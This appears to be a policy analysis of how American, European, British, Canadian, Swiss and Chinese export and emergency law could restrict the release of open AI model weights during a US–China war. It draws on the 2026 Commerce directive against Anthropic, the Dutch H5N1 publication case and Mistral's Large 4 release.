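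BIS could probably restrict open weights without Congress. Its regulations, by their own terms, set out how far the government has used its legal authority, which may extend further. BIS put the Diffusion rule into effect before collecting public comments. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, BIS took about a week to publish a foreign direct product rule covering all of Russia. A rule on open weights could appear about as quickly in a war over Taiwan, especially if officials had drafted it beforehand.

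The courts are a bigger obstacle. A French lab working in France would have little claim to American constitutional protection, but the American websites that host its models and the Americans who download them would have a claim. A federal appeals court held in Junger v. Daley (2000) that source code is protected speech, but whether model weights are also protected is unsettled. A challenge might take months and still fail, because judges often defer to the government on national security in wartime.

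The rule would also be hard to enforce against foreign labs. BIS can fine an American company, and the Justice Department can prosecute its staff, but if a French lab ignored the rule, BIS's main option would be to cut it off from American goods and services. The French government might object to that even if it disliked the release.

### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

The Commerce Department can act quickly against an American lab. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter about its new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to them anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Reddie, an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief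 executive, Andy Jassy, had warned officials about it.

Mayer Brown explains that Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second was a BIS rule that lets the government require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick used the second power to restrict access for all non-Americans, whatever their country or purpose, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

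Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. There was no exemption for allies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. Seventeen months earlier, the Diffusion rule had given 18 allies easier treatment.

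A second letter, on 26 June, lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for listed trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but did not cover Fable 5. The partners that Anthropic described were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, so a French employee of an American power company could use the model before the French government could. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after about two and a half weeks of negotiations. S&P Global (2026) described the outcome as a partial reversal.

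The main legal dispute is whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as an export, since the user receives answers but never the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the deemed-export rule covers the release of technology or source code, and that BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access does not count as release. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also treated the use of cloud software as a service that its rules do not cover. Congress was already considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

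The government's best reply is that access to a model gradually transfers its abilities through distillation, in which someone sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, but the rules still do not treat showing object code to a foreign national as an export. The comparison is good, though copying a model's abilities through its answers may be much easier than recovering source code.

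Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute.

The directive is a weak precedent for controlling open weights abroad. Commerce was dealing with an American company whose weights were private and, as far as is known, stored in the United States. It would have none of those advantages if it sent a letter to Mistral. It would need a foreign direct product rule that covered the model, and Mistral could respond by publishing the weights.

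The directive is more useful as a guide to how Washington would behave. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place because company letters did not require one. The State Department, which would normally raise allies' concerns, did not have to sign off. He also said companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit the spread of models if they did not cooperate voluntarily. An American lab that had planned an open release would probably take that warning seriously, and so might a foreign lab with a large American business.

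### Chips, cloud, hosting and sanctions

Washington could also put pressure on the American companies that foreign labs depend on. Many labs post their weights on Hugging Face and their code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and either company could take down a page within hours. Published weights are outside export law, so the government would have to ask for their removal or find another legal basis for ordering it.

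The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides the source of cryptocurrency payments, in August 2022. In response, GitHub took down its code and suspended its developers' accounts. Treasury clarified the next month that Americans could still copy and publish the code, and GitHub restored it. A company worried about penalties may temporarily remove more than the law requires. But a lab can post a file on its own website or with a European host, and once other people have copied the weights, a takedown does little to limit access to them.

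Withdrawing cloud services could do more damage. A lab that rented all its computers from an American provider would have to stop training the same day, and might lose its hosted products too. BIS's authority over remote access is uncertain, but the Treasury already restricts some cloud services under its Russia sanctions. Mistral has its own data centres, so it is less exposed than a start-up that rents everything. A cutoff would also seriously harm American interests, because every foreign customer of an American cloud company would wonder whether it could lose service too.

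Chip supply is the strongest long-term lever. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China account for about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI. The Diffusion rule would have required foreign buyers of advanced chips to certify that they would not let companies based outside the listed countries rent them to train the largest models. A wartime version could make buyers promise not to publish weights. A lab that refused would keep the chips it already had, and 4,000 Blackwell GPUs could keep producing useful models for years. Software might become a problem sooner, because a new BIS licence requirement on hardware also covers later renewals of the software keys needed to use that hardware.

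Sanctions are the harshest option. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Treasury could freeze a lab's assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. But the Berman Amendment bars the Treasury from using this power to restrict informational materials. Research papers would almost certainly qualify, and published weights arguably would too. The Treasury could therefore cut a lab off from American banks, investors and suppliers but might still be unable to stop Americans from downloading its models.

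Sanctions can also affect who takes part in open projects. In October 2024 maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system, removed eleven Russian developers from the project's list of maintainers, though the code stayed public. The Linux Foundation later cited American sanctions as the reason for the removals, as inno3 recounts.

The table is a judgement of how the four levers would compare if Washington used them against a lab in an allied country. It lists them from fastest to slowest.

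| Lever | Time to take effect | Cost to Washington | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown by an American host | Hours | Low | Copies remain elsewhere |
| Loss of American cloud services | Hours to days | High | Little effect on labs with their own data centres |
| Sanctions on the lab | Days | Very high | An open break with an ally; published material may be exempt |
| Conditions on new chips | Months or longer | Moderate | Existing chips keep working |

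Conditions on chip sales would do the United States the second-least harm, because they apply to future sales and buyers have few good alternatives. Sanctions on a leading French or Canadian company would probably do Washington more harm than a single model release could justify, unless the model was exceptionally dangerous. In a crisis lasting a few weeks, only restrictions on hosting and cloud services would make much difference. In a long war, a lab planning its next training run would have to worry about access to chips.

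All of these forms of pressure would work better as private threats made before publication. An official could tell a lab that its next chip order might be delayed if it posted a model that month. The official would not need to decide whether the exclusion for published information applied, and the lab might never tell anyone about the conversation.

American officials discussed using some of these powers in 2026, but against Chinese models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that some suggested export controls on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. An article in Lawfare quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying sanctions were "on the table" and describes an opposing letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other technology companies and organisations. These companies would probably resist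 broad limits on European models, at least until fighting began.

### China's export rules

China's export law gives foreign labs less protection on paper than American law does. Under Article 49 of its dual-use regulations, which took effect in December 2024, the commerce ministry can control items made outside China if they contain Chinese components or if their makers used Chinese technology. The article sets no general minimum percentage of Chinese content. inno3 notes that neither these regulations nor the 2020 Export Control Law exempts published or open-source software.

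Article 49 could affect labs that build on Chinese models. A Singaporean model fine-tuned from Qwen arguably uses Chinese technology, so Beijing could claim authority over who receives it. That claim would be odd, since a Chinese company had already released the original weights publicly, and it would be hard to enforce against a lab with no business in China. A lab that sold products there would have more reason to worry.

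In April 2026 China's State Council issued two decrees, one on supply chain security and one on countering foreign states' improper use of their laws beyond their borders. inno3 describes the decrees as a response to American and European measures. A third-country lab that the United States ordered to cut off Chinese users might face Chinese penalties if it complied and American penalties if it refused.

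On 16 October 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would require approval to deploy restricted models overseas, but would not restrict foreign users who access them through a website, app or programming interface. The US government had tried to control that kind of access in June.

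The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it simplifies licensing for open-source exports. This would partly fill the gap in the 2024 regulations. A lab in Singapore or Paris could probably keep using the Qwen weights it had already downloaded. Access to new Chinese releases is less certain, because officials could refuse even a simplified licence. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

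Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights without new rules. It had not done so by August 2026. Webster thinks officials valued the international attention and customers that open models bring, and expected American labs to run into any serious dangers first. He thinks they would step in if they saw security risks that outweighed those benefits and couldn't be reduced in other ways.

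A war could quickly change that calculation, since American forces could download Chinese models too. If Beijing then stopped new releases, third-country labs that build on Chinese models would have to use ageing versions or train their own from scratch. The few labs that can train their own, including Mistral, would matter much more to everyone still relying on open weights, and both Washington and Beijing would have more reason to care what those labs published.

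## When publishing counts as an export under the labs' own national law

The US government has no easy legal way to stop a foreign lab from publishing, but the lab's own government might. France, the UK, Canada and Switzerland can forbid some exports of software and know-how, and under EU law, posting a file where foreigners can download it is an export. However, none of these countries' control lists appears to cover a general-purpose language model, and all exempt material that is already public. A government that wanted to block a release would probably have to use some other power before the lab posted the file.

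### How an upload becomes an export

*Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2021) binds all member states directly and controls dual-use items, which are goods, software or technology with both civil and military uses. Under Article 2, exporting includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. A Paris lab that puts weights on a public server therefore exports them, even if the server is also in Paris. The exporter is whoever decides to make the weights available, which would normally be the lab.

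Items on the EU's common control list, which has more than 1,800 entries, automatically need an export licence. The Commission's latest version took effect on 20 November 2026. *Check your material master*, a summary by the German trade-software company AEB, mentions new entries for chipmaking equipment and gas-turbine technology but none for AI models.

A general-purpose model such as Mistral's Large 4 therefore seems to need no licence, but a specialised one might. The list has long covered software specially designed to generate or deliver "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to take data or run instructions supplied from outside. A lab that trained a model specifically to write intrusion software would be in a weaker legal position than one whose general model turned out to be good at hacking.

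Weights are also hard to classify. The EU list defines software as programs, and technology as the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled product. Weights are numbers that do nothing until a program uses them, so they could arguably be either. American officials classed them as technology in the Diffusion rule. The classification matters because the EU's exemption for basic scientific research covers only technology, while its public-domain exemption covers both.

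### Is a model public before its release?

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) defines material in the public domain as technology or software that "has been made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Read literally, a model enters the public domain only after the lab posts it. If weights were on the control list, the lab would therefore need a licence to post them, and the public-domain exemption would cover only those who copied them later.

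Making a file available to users outside the EU is an export even before anyone downloads it, so the export and the publication happen at the same moment. If exporting meant only sending, a lab's lawyer could argue that nothing leaves the EU until the first foreign user downloads the file, by which time it is already public. Treating the upload itself as an export is the literal reading, and it also fits the purpose of the controls better, because otherwise anyone could avoid a licence for missile-guidance software by posting it online instead of emailing it to the buyer.

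Once the file is online, the exemption seems to apply even if the lab broke the law by posting it, because the definition does not require a lawful release. A prosecutor could still charge the lab, but people who passed the file on would have a good defence.

As under American law, a licence that forbids redistribution is more likely to put a model outside the exemption than one that only limits commercial use. The EU definition of "in the public domain" disregards copyright restrictions, so the lab could argue that its ban on redistribution is one. But it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights. If it doesn't, the ban rests on contract, and the model may fall outside the exemption. Weights that a lab gives only to approved users are not in the public domain.

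The research exemption covers work done mainly to learn fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". It might cover a paper on why large networks generalise, but probably not one on how to halve the cost of training.

### Notices and national lists

Article 4 of the EU regulation is a catch-all control, which can require a licence for an unlisted item because of its likely use. A lab needs a licence if the national authority informs it that its model may be intended for certain uses, including chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and military end-use in a country under an arms embargo.

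The public-domain exemption may not help a lab that receives such a notice. The exemption is a note to the control list, and Article 4 covers items outside the list. Article 8, on technical assistance, expressly exempts public information. Article 4 has no such wording, and a court might infer that lawmakers left it out deliberately.

Read literally, the military part of Article 4 doesn't cover China. An arms embargo counts only if it rests on a decision or common position of the Council, a decision of the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding UN resolution. The EU's embargo on China rests on a declaration its leaders made in June 1989. Officials could reply that a public release also reaches Russia and North Korea, which are under qualifying embargoes.

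Military end-use is also a narrow term. It mainly means building an item into weapons, or using equipment to develop, produce or maintain them. A model inside a drone's guidance system would count, but one that summarised reports for a staff officer probably would not. The provision on weapons of mass destruction is not limited by country, so it would be a better fit for a model that gave real help with designing pathogens.

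Some countries require a licence even without a notice if the exporter has grounds to suspect one of these uses. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026) lists 16 such countries, including Italy, Sweden and Finland, though Belgium applies the rule only in part. France, Germany and the Netherlands have not adopted it.

Article 9 also lets a member state prohibit exports of an unlisted item, or require a license for them, for reasons of public security. The state must notify the Commission but does not need its permission. France used this power in February 2024 to control quantum computers and technology for advanced chips.

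*EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) describes current lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. Finland's covers high-performance chips such as GPUs, but Lester mentions no entry for model weights on any of the three. The EU's general notes, including the public-domain exemption, apply to national lists unless an entry overrides them. A French minister could therefore add weights above a chosen training threshold to France's list and exclude their first publication from the exemption.

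Under Article 10, other member states could then use the French entry, but each would first have to tell its own exporter that the item might be intended for a use that threatened public security or human rights.

### One country can block what another allows

National authorities decide on licences, normally in the country where the exporter is established. France could therefore refuse a licence for a model while Germany allowed a similar one. A government that objects on security grounds to another's decision can demand consultations, which must finish within ten working days, but it cannot force the other to refuse the licence.

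An exception applies if the item is in a different member state. If a French lab applied for an individual licence for weights stored in Sweden, and the destinations included countries outside a short list of close partners, France would have to consult Sweden. A Swedish objection would bind France, so a lab that spread its computers across Europe might give a second government a veto.

An American request can lawfully influence the decision. Under Article 15, authorities weigh their international commitments, national foreign and security policy, the intended use and the risk of diversion. A French official could treat good relations with Washington as part of foreign policy, but would still need a legal power that covered the model.

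In practice, European authorities refuse few exports. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (June 2026) records 487 denials and 18,549 individual licences in 2024, about one denial for every 38 licences. China was the largest destination by value for individual and general authorisations. These figures mostly concern ordinary peacetime trade, so they are a weak guide to how governments would treat an AI model during a war.

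The same report records that in 2024 national officials discussed electronic transfers of technology and the definition of "exporter", both of which matter for open releases. The European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026) says the Commission has also begun an overall evaluation of the regulation. MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reports that a 12-week public consultation opened in July and was due to close on 15 October.

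Rewriting the regulation could take years. The Commission proposed the present version in 2016, and it became law in 2021. Updating the common list is faster. In May 2025 all the member states told the Commission they had accepted extra controls, and the new list took effect in November. Six months would still be too slow in a crisis, so a government would probably send a notice or write a national entry.

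### The Dutch bird flu case

The closest European test of these powers concerned research on H5N1 bird flu. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made the virus spread through the air between ferrets. The team found that as few as five mutations could make this happen. H5N1 had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person.

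Fouchier submitted a paper to the American journal *Science*. In December 2011 a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended removing details that would help someone repeat the work. The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence, because the EU control list covered both the virus and technology for developing or producing it.

In a March 2012 letter, included in the Tweede Kamer (Dutch lower house) papers *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), ministers said they had already licensed Fouchier to share details with a small group of health experts at a World Health Organization meeting, under strict conditions. For the paper itself, they were considering full publication, full access for a limited group, partial publication or no publication.

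The American board reversed its advice on 30 March. In April Fouchier said he would send the revised paper to *Science* without a licence, expecting that the Dutch government could not stop an American journal from printing it. A ministry spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012).

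On 23 April the government brought together thirty experts, including the researchers and representatives of the journals and the American government. Fouchier applied for a licence under protest the next day and received it on 27 April. In the letter announcing the decision, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), the responsible state secretary, Bleker, cited the American board's favourable advice and Washington's acceptance of it. *Science* published the paper in June.

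Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court. Charatsis sets out the arguments in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*. Fouchier argued that his study of how viruses spread was basic research and that his methods were already public. The government answered that individual experiments had practical aims and that known methods had produced new results.

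In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It held that making the H5N1 virus airborne was "a practical goal" and that new findings were not in the public domain just because the methods used were already published. It also held that courts should read the exemptions strictly and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic research, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*.

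An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in July 2015, but on procedural grounds. Fouchier had received an unconditional licence, so he had nothing to gain from an appeal, and the lower court should not have heard the case. In Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, the biosecurity researcher Koos van der Bruggen said most people still thought scientists needed a licence. A researcher who disagreed could go to court before applying, or after a refusal.

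### What the case means for model weights

The Dutch case shows that a European government can treat sending a paper to a journal as an export and threaten the author with prison. The case set no binding precedent, because the only ruling on the exemptions came from a lower court and no longer stands, and the EU's highest court never considered the question.

The reasoning could still persuade another judge. If making a virus airborne is a practical goal, training a model to write software very probably is too. A lab that used published methods to train a new model could not easily claim that the weights were already public.

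But the virus was on the control list, and general-purpose models appear not to be. Fouchier pointed out that the ruling did not affect his work on H7N9, another bird flu virus, because it was not on the list. Without a notice or a new list entry, most labs' work would also be unaffected.

The licence also covered sending a manuscript to the United States, as a later letter in the Tweede Kamer series confirms. The court did not have to decide how to license a file that anyone could download. An individual EU licence names one end-user or consignee, which could be a journal in the Dutch case, but a public release of weights has no single recipient.

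Peer review gave Dutch officials months to act, but a lab can post weights in an afternoon. The EU's AI Act may provide some warning, because developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 training operations, as Large 4 probably did. But the notice goes to the Commission's AI officials, and national export authorities might not hear of it in time.

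### Britain

British law protects publication more explicitly. Under section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002, ministers may not make an export control order that restricts making information generally available to the public, or communicating it in the ordinary course of research, unless the restriction is necessary and goes no further than necessary. The minister judges what is necessary given the circumstances at the time. In a war with China, necessity would probably be easy to argue for a dangerous model and much harder to argue for an ordinary one.

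Britain also has a military end-use control that has covered China since 2022. It lets the government notify an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence because it may go to Chinese military or security bodies. An official could send that notice within a day, but nobody has tested whether such a notice covers a publicly posted file.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 might give the British government another way to restrict publication. Ministers used it in 2022 to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. But Parliament wrote the act for acquisitions, including acquisitions of rights to use valuable information, and applying it to a public licence would require a broad reading.

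Two other powers are of limited use against publication. The Patents Act 1977 allows officials to prohibit publication of an invention on national security grounds, but only after someone applies for a patent. The National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence, which can carry a life sentence, to disclose protected information for a prejudicial purpose, but the offence requires a link to a foreign power. It would be hard to convict a lab under the 2023 Act for publicly posting its own unclassified model.

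### France

France can use the EU powers and has a separate regime for protecting sensitive research. Laboratories in designated restricted zones need government approval before they admit staff or visitors. This requirement controls who sees the work but does not directly stop the lab from publishing it.

The French penal code has a more threatening provision. It punishes making data accessible to a foreign power or foreign organisation with up to 15 years in prison if disclosure could harm the nation's fundamental interests, which include essential parts of its scientific and economic potential. A prosecutor could argue that a public upload makes the data accessible to China, though the offence was plainly not designed for open science.

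The French cabinet can also requisition people, goods and services by decree in response to a serious threat, including one that triggers France's international defence commitments. That might let it take over a lab's computers. A lab could ask an administrative judge for urgent protection of a fundamental freedom, and the judge should normally rule within 48 hours.

### Canada and Switzerland

Canada requires a permit to transfer technology on its Export Control List, and disclosing listed technology to someone abroad counts as a transfer. Its catch-all rule for unlisted technology covers uses in weapons of mass destruction and missiles but not ordinary military use. The cabinet can add items to the list by order. It did so in 2024 for quantum computers and advanced chips, and the order took effect about a month after publication.

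Under Canada's research-security policy, federal agencies have since May 2024 refused grants for sensitive research, including some AI work, if a researcher on the project is affiliated with a listed foreign institution. The policy does not forbid publication, and it does not affect companies that need no grant.

Canada's Emergencies Act gives the government much stronger powers in a war. The cabinet can declare a war emergency over an armed conflict involving Canada "or any of its allies", if the conflict amounts to a national emergency and other laws cannot deal with it. A US–China war might qualify even if Canada was not fighting. The cabinet could then issue orders immediately, subject to review by Parliament, and people who suffered losses as a result could claim compensation.

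Switzerland's Goods Control Act uses a list much like the EU's and has similar exemptions. The constitution lets the Swiss government act faster by issuing temporary emergency ordinances against serious threats to external security. Such an ordinance could take effect the same day but would lapse after six months unless the government sent Parliament a bill. Neutrality law would require any ban on publication to apply equally to the United States and China.

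The comparison below assumes that each government wants to stop one named, unlisted model.

| Country | Trigger | Speed | Remedy for the lab | New act of parliament? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | A catch-all notice or new national entry | Days for a notice, weeks for an entry | Urgent hearing in an administrative court | No |
| Britain | An end-use notice or new control order | Days to weeks | Judicial review | Probably not |
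| Canada | A new list entry or war emergency | About a month, or days in an emergency | Federal Court; compensation under the Emergencies Act | No |
| Switzerland | An emergency ordinance | Hours to days | Court review, with limits in security cases | Not for the first six months |

A permanent system in which officials inspected every strong model before release would probably need new legislation in all four countries, as would most forms of compulsory sharing. Export law lets a government stop a lab from publishing, but does not let it force the lab to hand its weights to Washington.

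## Why labs publish, and what war would do to their reasons

France, Britain, Canada and Switzerland could each stop a release if officials acted before the upload. How often officials would have to step in depends on how much the labs want to publish. War would probably make published models more valuable to customers, but it would also make publishing riskier for any company that needs American chips. Companies and universities could therefore behave quite differently.

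### What labs gain from publishing

Companies publish mainly to win customers. A bank that runs its fraud checks on a hosted model loses those checks if the provider ends access, whether by choice or on its government's orders. If the bank has the weights on its own machines, the provider can't cut it off. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote in a LinkedIn post that closed providers gain "immense leverage" over their customers. Stan (2026) notes in *Mistral CEO* that this argument also promotes Mistral's paid products.

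Publishing also attracts developers. They try a free model, build tools around it and report its faults, and some later persuade their employers to pay for support. This matters most to young companies with small sales teams.

Any lab that can't match American salaries can use openness to recruit, because researchers like to do work that outsiders can read and use. The June 2026 order against Anthropic also shut out the company's foreign staff. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as a major opportunity for European, Canadian and Asian labs to hire such people. However, the Council thought France had few jobs at the frontier outside Mistral and AMI Labs.

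National prestige matters more to governments and the labs they fund. A secret model does little for a country's reputation because foreigners can't download and admire it.

University researchers publish because their careers depend on it. Hiring committees count papers and citations, and a doctoral student may have only three or four years to build a record. Funders also set open-access rules. The EU's Horizon Europe programme requires grant holders to make peer-reviewed papers free to read as soon as they appear, and Britain's main public research funder has a similar policy.

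The open-access rules are a weaker reason to publish than they seem. They govern how a paper appears once a researcher decides to publish it, and they generally don't require anyone to release model weights. Horizon Europe also accepts security as a reason to withhold data. A university could usually keep a model private without breaking its grant conditions.

### The release of Mistral Large 4

Five days after Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models, Mistral's Mensch promised a new open-weight model for that summer, with early access in July, according to Baba Aissa (2026) in *« On s’est retrouvés sous les projecteurs »*. Mistral missed that date. On 6 October it opened a public preview of Large 4, only as a hosted service, and said it would release the weights by the end of the month.

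According to Mistral, selected testers, including state authorities, had a version of the model with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities" during the three weeks of testing before it published the weights. Mistral described its early testers only as governments and enterprises, so it is unclear which governments took part (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

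Mistral published the weights on 29 October. The wait had allowed time for safety tests and for more training, which raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28 to 41 percent. Mistral had announced its deadline in advance and kept to it, which suggests that the authorities could test the model but not veto its release.

Mistral says it trained the trillion-parameter model on 3,800 GPUs, slightly fewer than the 4,000 that Ortiz (2026) gives in *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*. It takes eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs to run the standard version and four to run a compressed one, so most customers would need a data centre or a hosting company.

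*Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the licence lets anyone use, change, retrain and pass on the model, including commercially. A carmaker, for example, can run it in its own offices for free. The main exception is that companies selling customers access to hosted models need a separate agreement with Mistral for any commercial use. Because most people may redistribute the weights, the weights probably count as published under American export law and as public-domain material under EU export law.

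Customers didn't know these terms when the preview began. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) found that Mistral's documentation listed both the weights and the licence as "coming soon", while the previous model had the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The new terms protect Mistral's hosting revenue from larger cloud companies, but they don't stop an army from running the model privately.

Mistral sells Large 4 as a model that no vendor can switch off. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, said "business continuity" was the top request from customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). He argued that once weights are public, "it's impossible to cut off access".

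That is true of the copy a customer already has, but not of later versions. Mistral has said that Large 4 might make attacks on other people's systems easier and that it plans to tighten the safeguards over the coming months. Cornelißen points out that customers who run their own copies must download a new version to get those changes. If Mistral stopped publishing during a war, its customers would keep a working model that gradually became outdated.

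### Private copies and restrictive licences

Mistral makes its money from services that accompany its model weights: hosted access in Europe and the United States, guaranteed service levels, custom training and computing capacity. In August 2026 it also began hosting GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. But most of Mistral's customers run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments, according to the company's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*.

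A customer who fears being cut off needs its own copy of the weights, but the weights don't have to be public. In May 2025 Mistral kept the weights of its Medium 3 model private but let businesses pay to run the model on their own hardware. The next month it published the small version of its reasoning model, Magistral, and kept the larger version private. During a war, Mistral could go back to private sales and supply paying customers in friendly countries without posting anything online.

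The commercial case for open publication has a serious weakness, because a European bank would get most of what it wants from a private copy of the weights. Public weights still have some advantages. Customers can test them before paying, and they don't have to worry about what happens to their contract if Mistral fails or a government intervenes. Export law also treats private transfers more strictly than published files. Mistral would have to decide whether these advantages justified a fight with Washington.

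Cohere, based in Toronto, has relied on more restrictive licences. In March 2025 it published the weights of its Command A model for non-commercial use only. A business could test the model for free but needed a contract to use it in its work. If Cohere ended the contract, the business would keep a working copy but lose the right to use it commercially. Mistral has used similar terms for some models, according to IntuitionLabs. These licences give a customer less protection than Large 4's does.

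### Reactions to the June shutdown

The shutdown of Anthropic's models gave Mistral a real example to support its sales argument. Birchall (2026) reports in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers and said its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year. Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that almost nobody had previously taken the possibility of an American cutoff seriously.

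There is much less evidence that customers changed what they bought. Birchall cites research by CUDO Compute, a cloud company, in which 46 percent of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI workloads in their home market, compared with 36 percent overall. But 43 percent said cost and performance outweighed sovereignty. CUDO has an interest in the subject, and Birchall presents the figures as describing demand up to the shutdown, so they do not measure its effect. Warner said most executives he spoke to still put cost and performance first.

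Politicians reacted more strongly. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, called the shutdown a "wake-up call". Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, also describes a European Commission package that aims for €422 billion in investment over a decade, but the Commission had announced it nine days before the shutdown and had not settled how to pay for it. Under its proposals, only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard, and all suppliers could compete for the rest.

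The French AI and Digital Council thought Europe had done more to increase the supply of European technology than to create demand for it, and called for a preference for European suppliers in public procurement. Such a preference could help Mistral a great deal. But a ministry can buy a private copy of a European model as easily as one that has been published, so the preference wouldn't necessarily keep models open.

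Mistral's fundraising is also weaker evidence than it appears. The company raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Nolan had reported on 16 June, four days after the shutdown, that Mistral was in talks to raise $3.5 billion at a valuation of $23.2 billion. At the exchange rate in the same article, €3 billion is almost exactly $3.5 billion and €21 billion is about $24.4 billion, so the final valuation was only about 5 percent above the one discussed in June. The talks had probably begun before the shutdown, so we can infer little from the deal about the shutdown's effect.

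Governments also tried to regain access to American models. The EU negotiated with the White House over access to Anthropic's models (The Next Web, 2026). In late June, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Its senior digital official, Roberto Viola, asked Washington to guarantee future access to American chips and models but got nothing, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026).

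Reiners thinks Europeans exaggerate the danger of a deliberate cutoff. He believes Washington was reacting hastily to an alleged security flaw, and that it has less self-destructive ways to pressure allies than shutting off its most profitable companies. He may be right about peacetime, but in a war Washington could ask for European restraint on publishing in return for the guarantee that Viola wanted. A government that badly needed American cyber models to defend its power grid might think that a good bargain, even if its leading lab did not.

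### Revenue, investors and chips

*Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 40 percent of Mistral's revenue comes from American and other non-European clients. Booz Allen, an American contractor that does a lot of defence work, tested Mistral's Large 4 and praised it in the release announcement. During a war with China, an American contractor would find it awkward to keep buying from a company whose next model the Chinese military could download on the day of its release.

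Mistral's investors have similar problems. Samsung led the September funding round (Euronews, *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round*, 2026). Samsung makes memory chips in China and is building a large chip plant in Texas, so it needs good relations with both governments. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in 2025 and is already affected by American export controls. Neither would want Mistral to provoke Washington over a single model. Samsung might also dislike a policy that openly favoured the United States, so the board could find it easiest to delay a release quietly.

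Chips are Mistral's greatest weakness. Stock said the company trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster, and it hopes to build up to one gigawatt of capacity by 2030, a hundred times as much. At the same power per chip, that would mean about 380,000 GPUs, presumably nearly all of them American designs. This figure is rough because later chips will use different amounts of power. But with plans to grow that much, Mistral could lose far more if Washington delayed its orders than a company that wanted to stay the same size.

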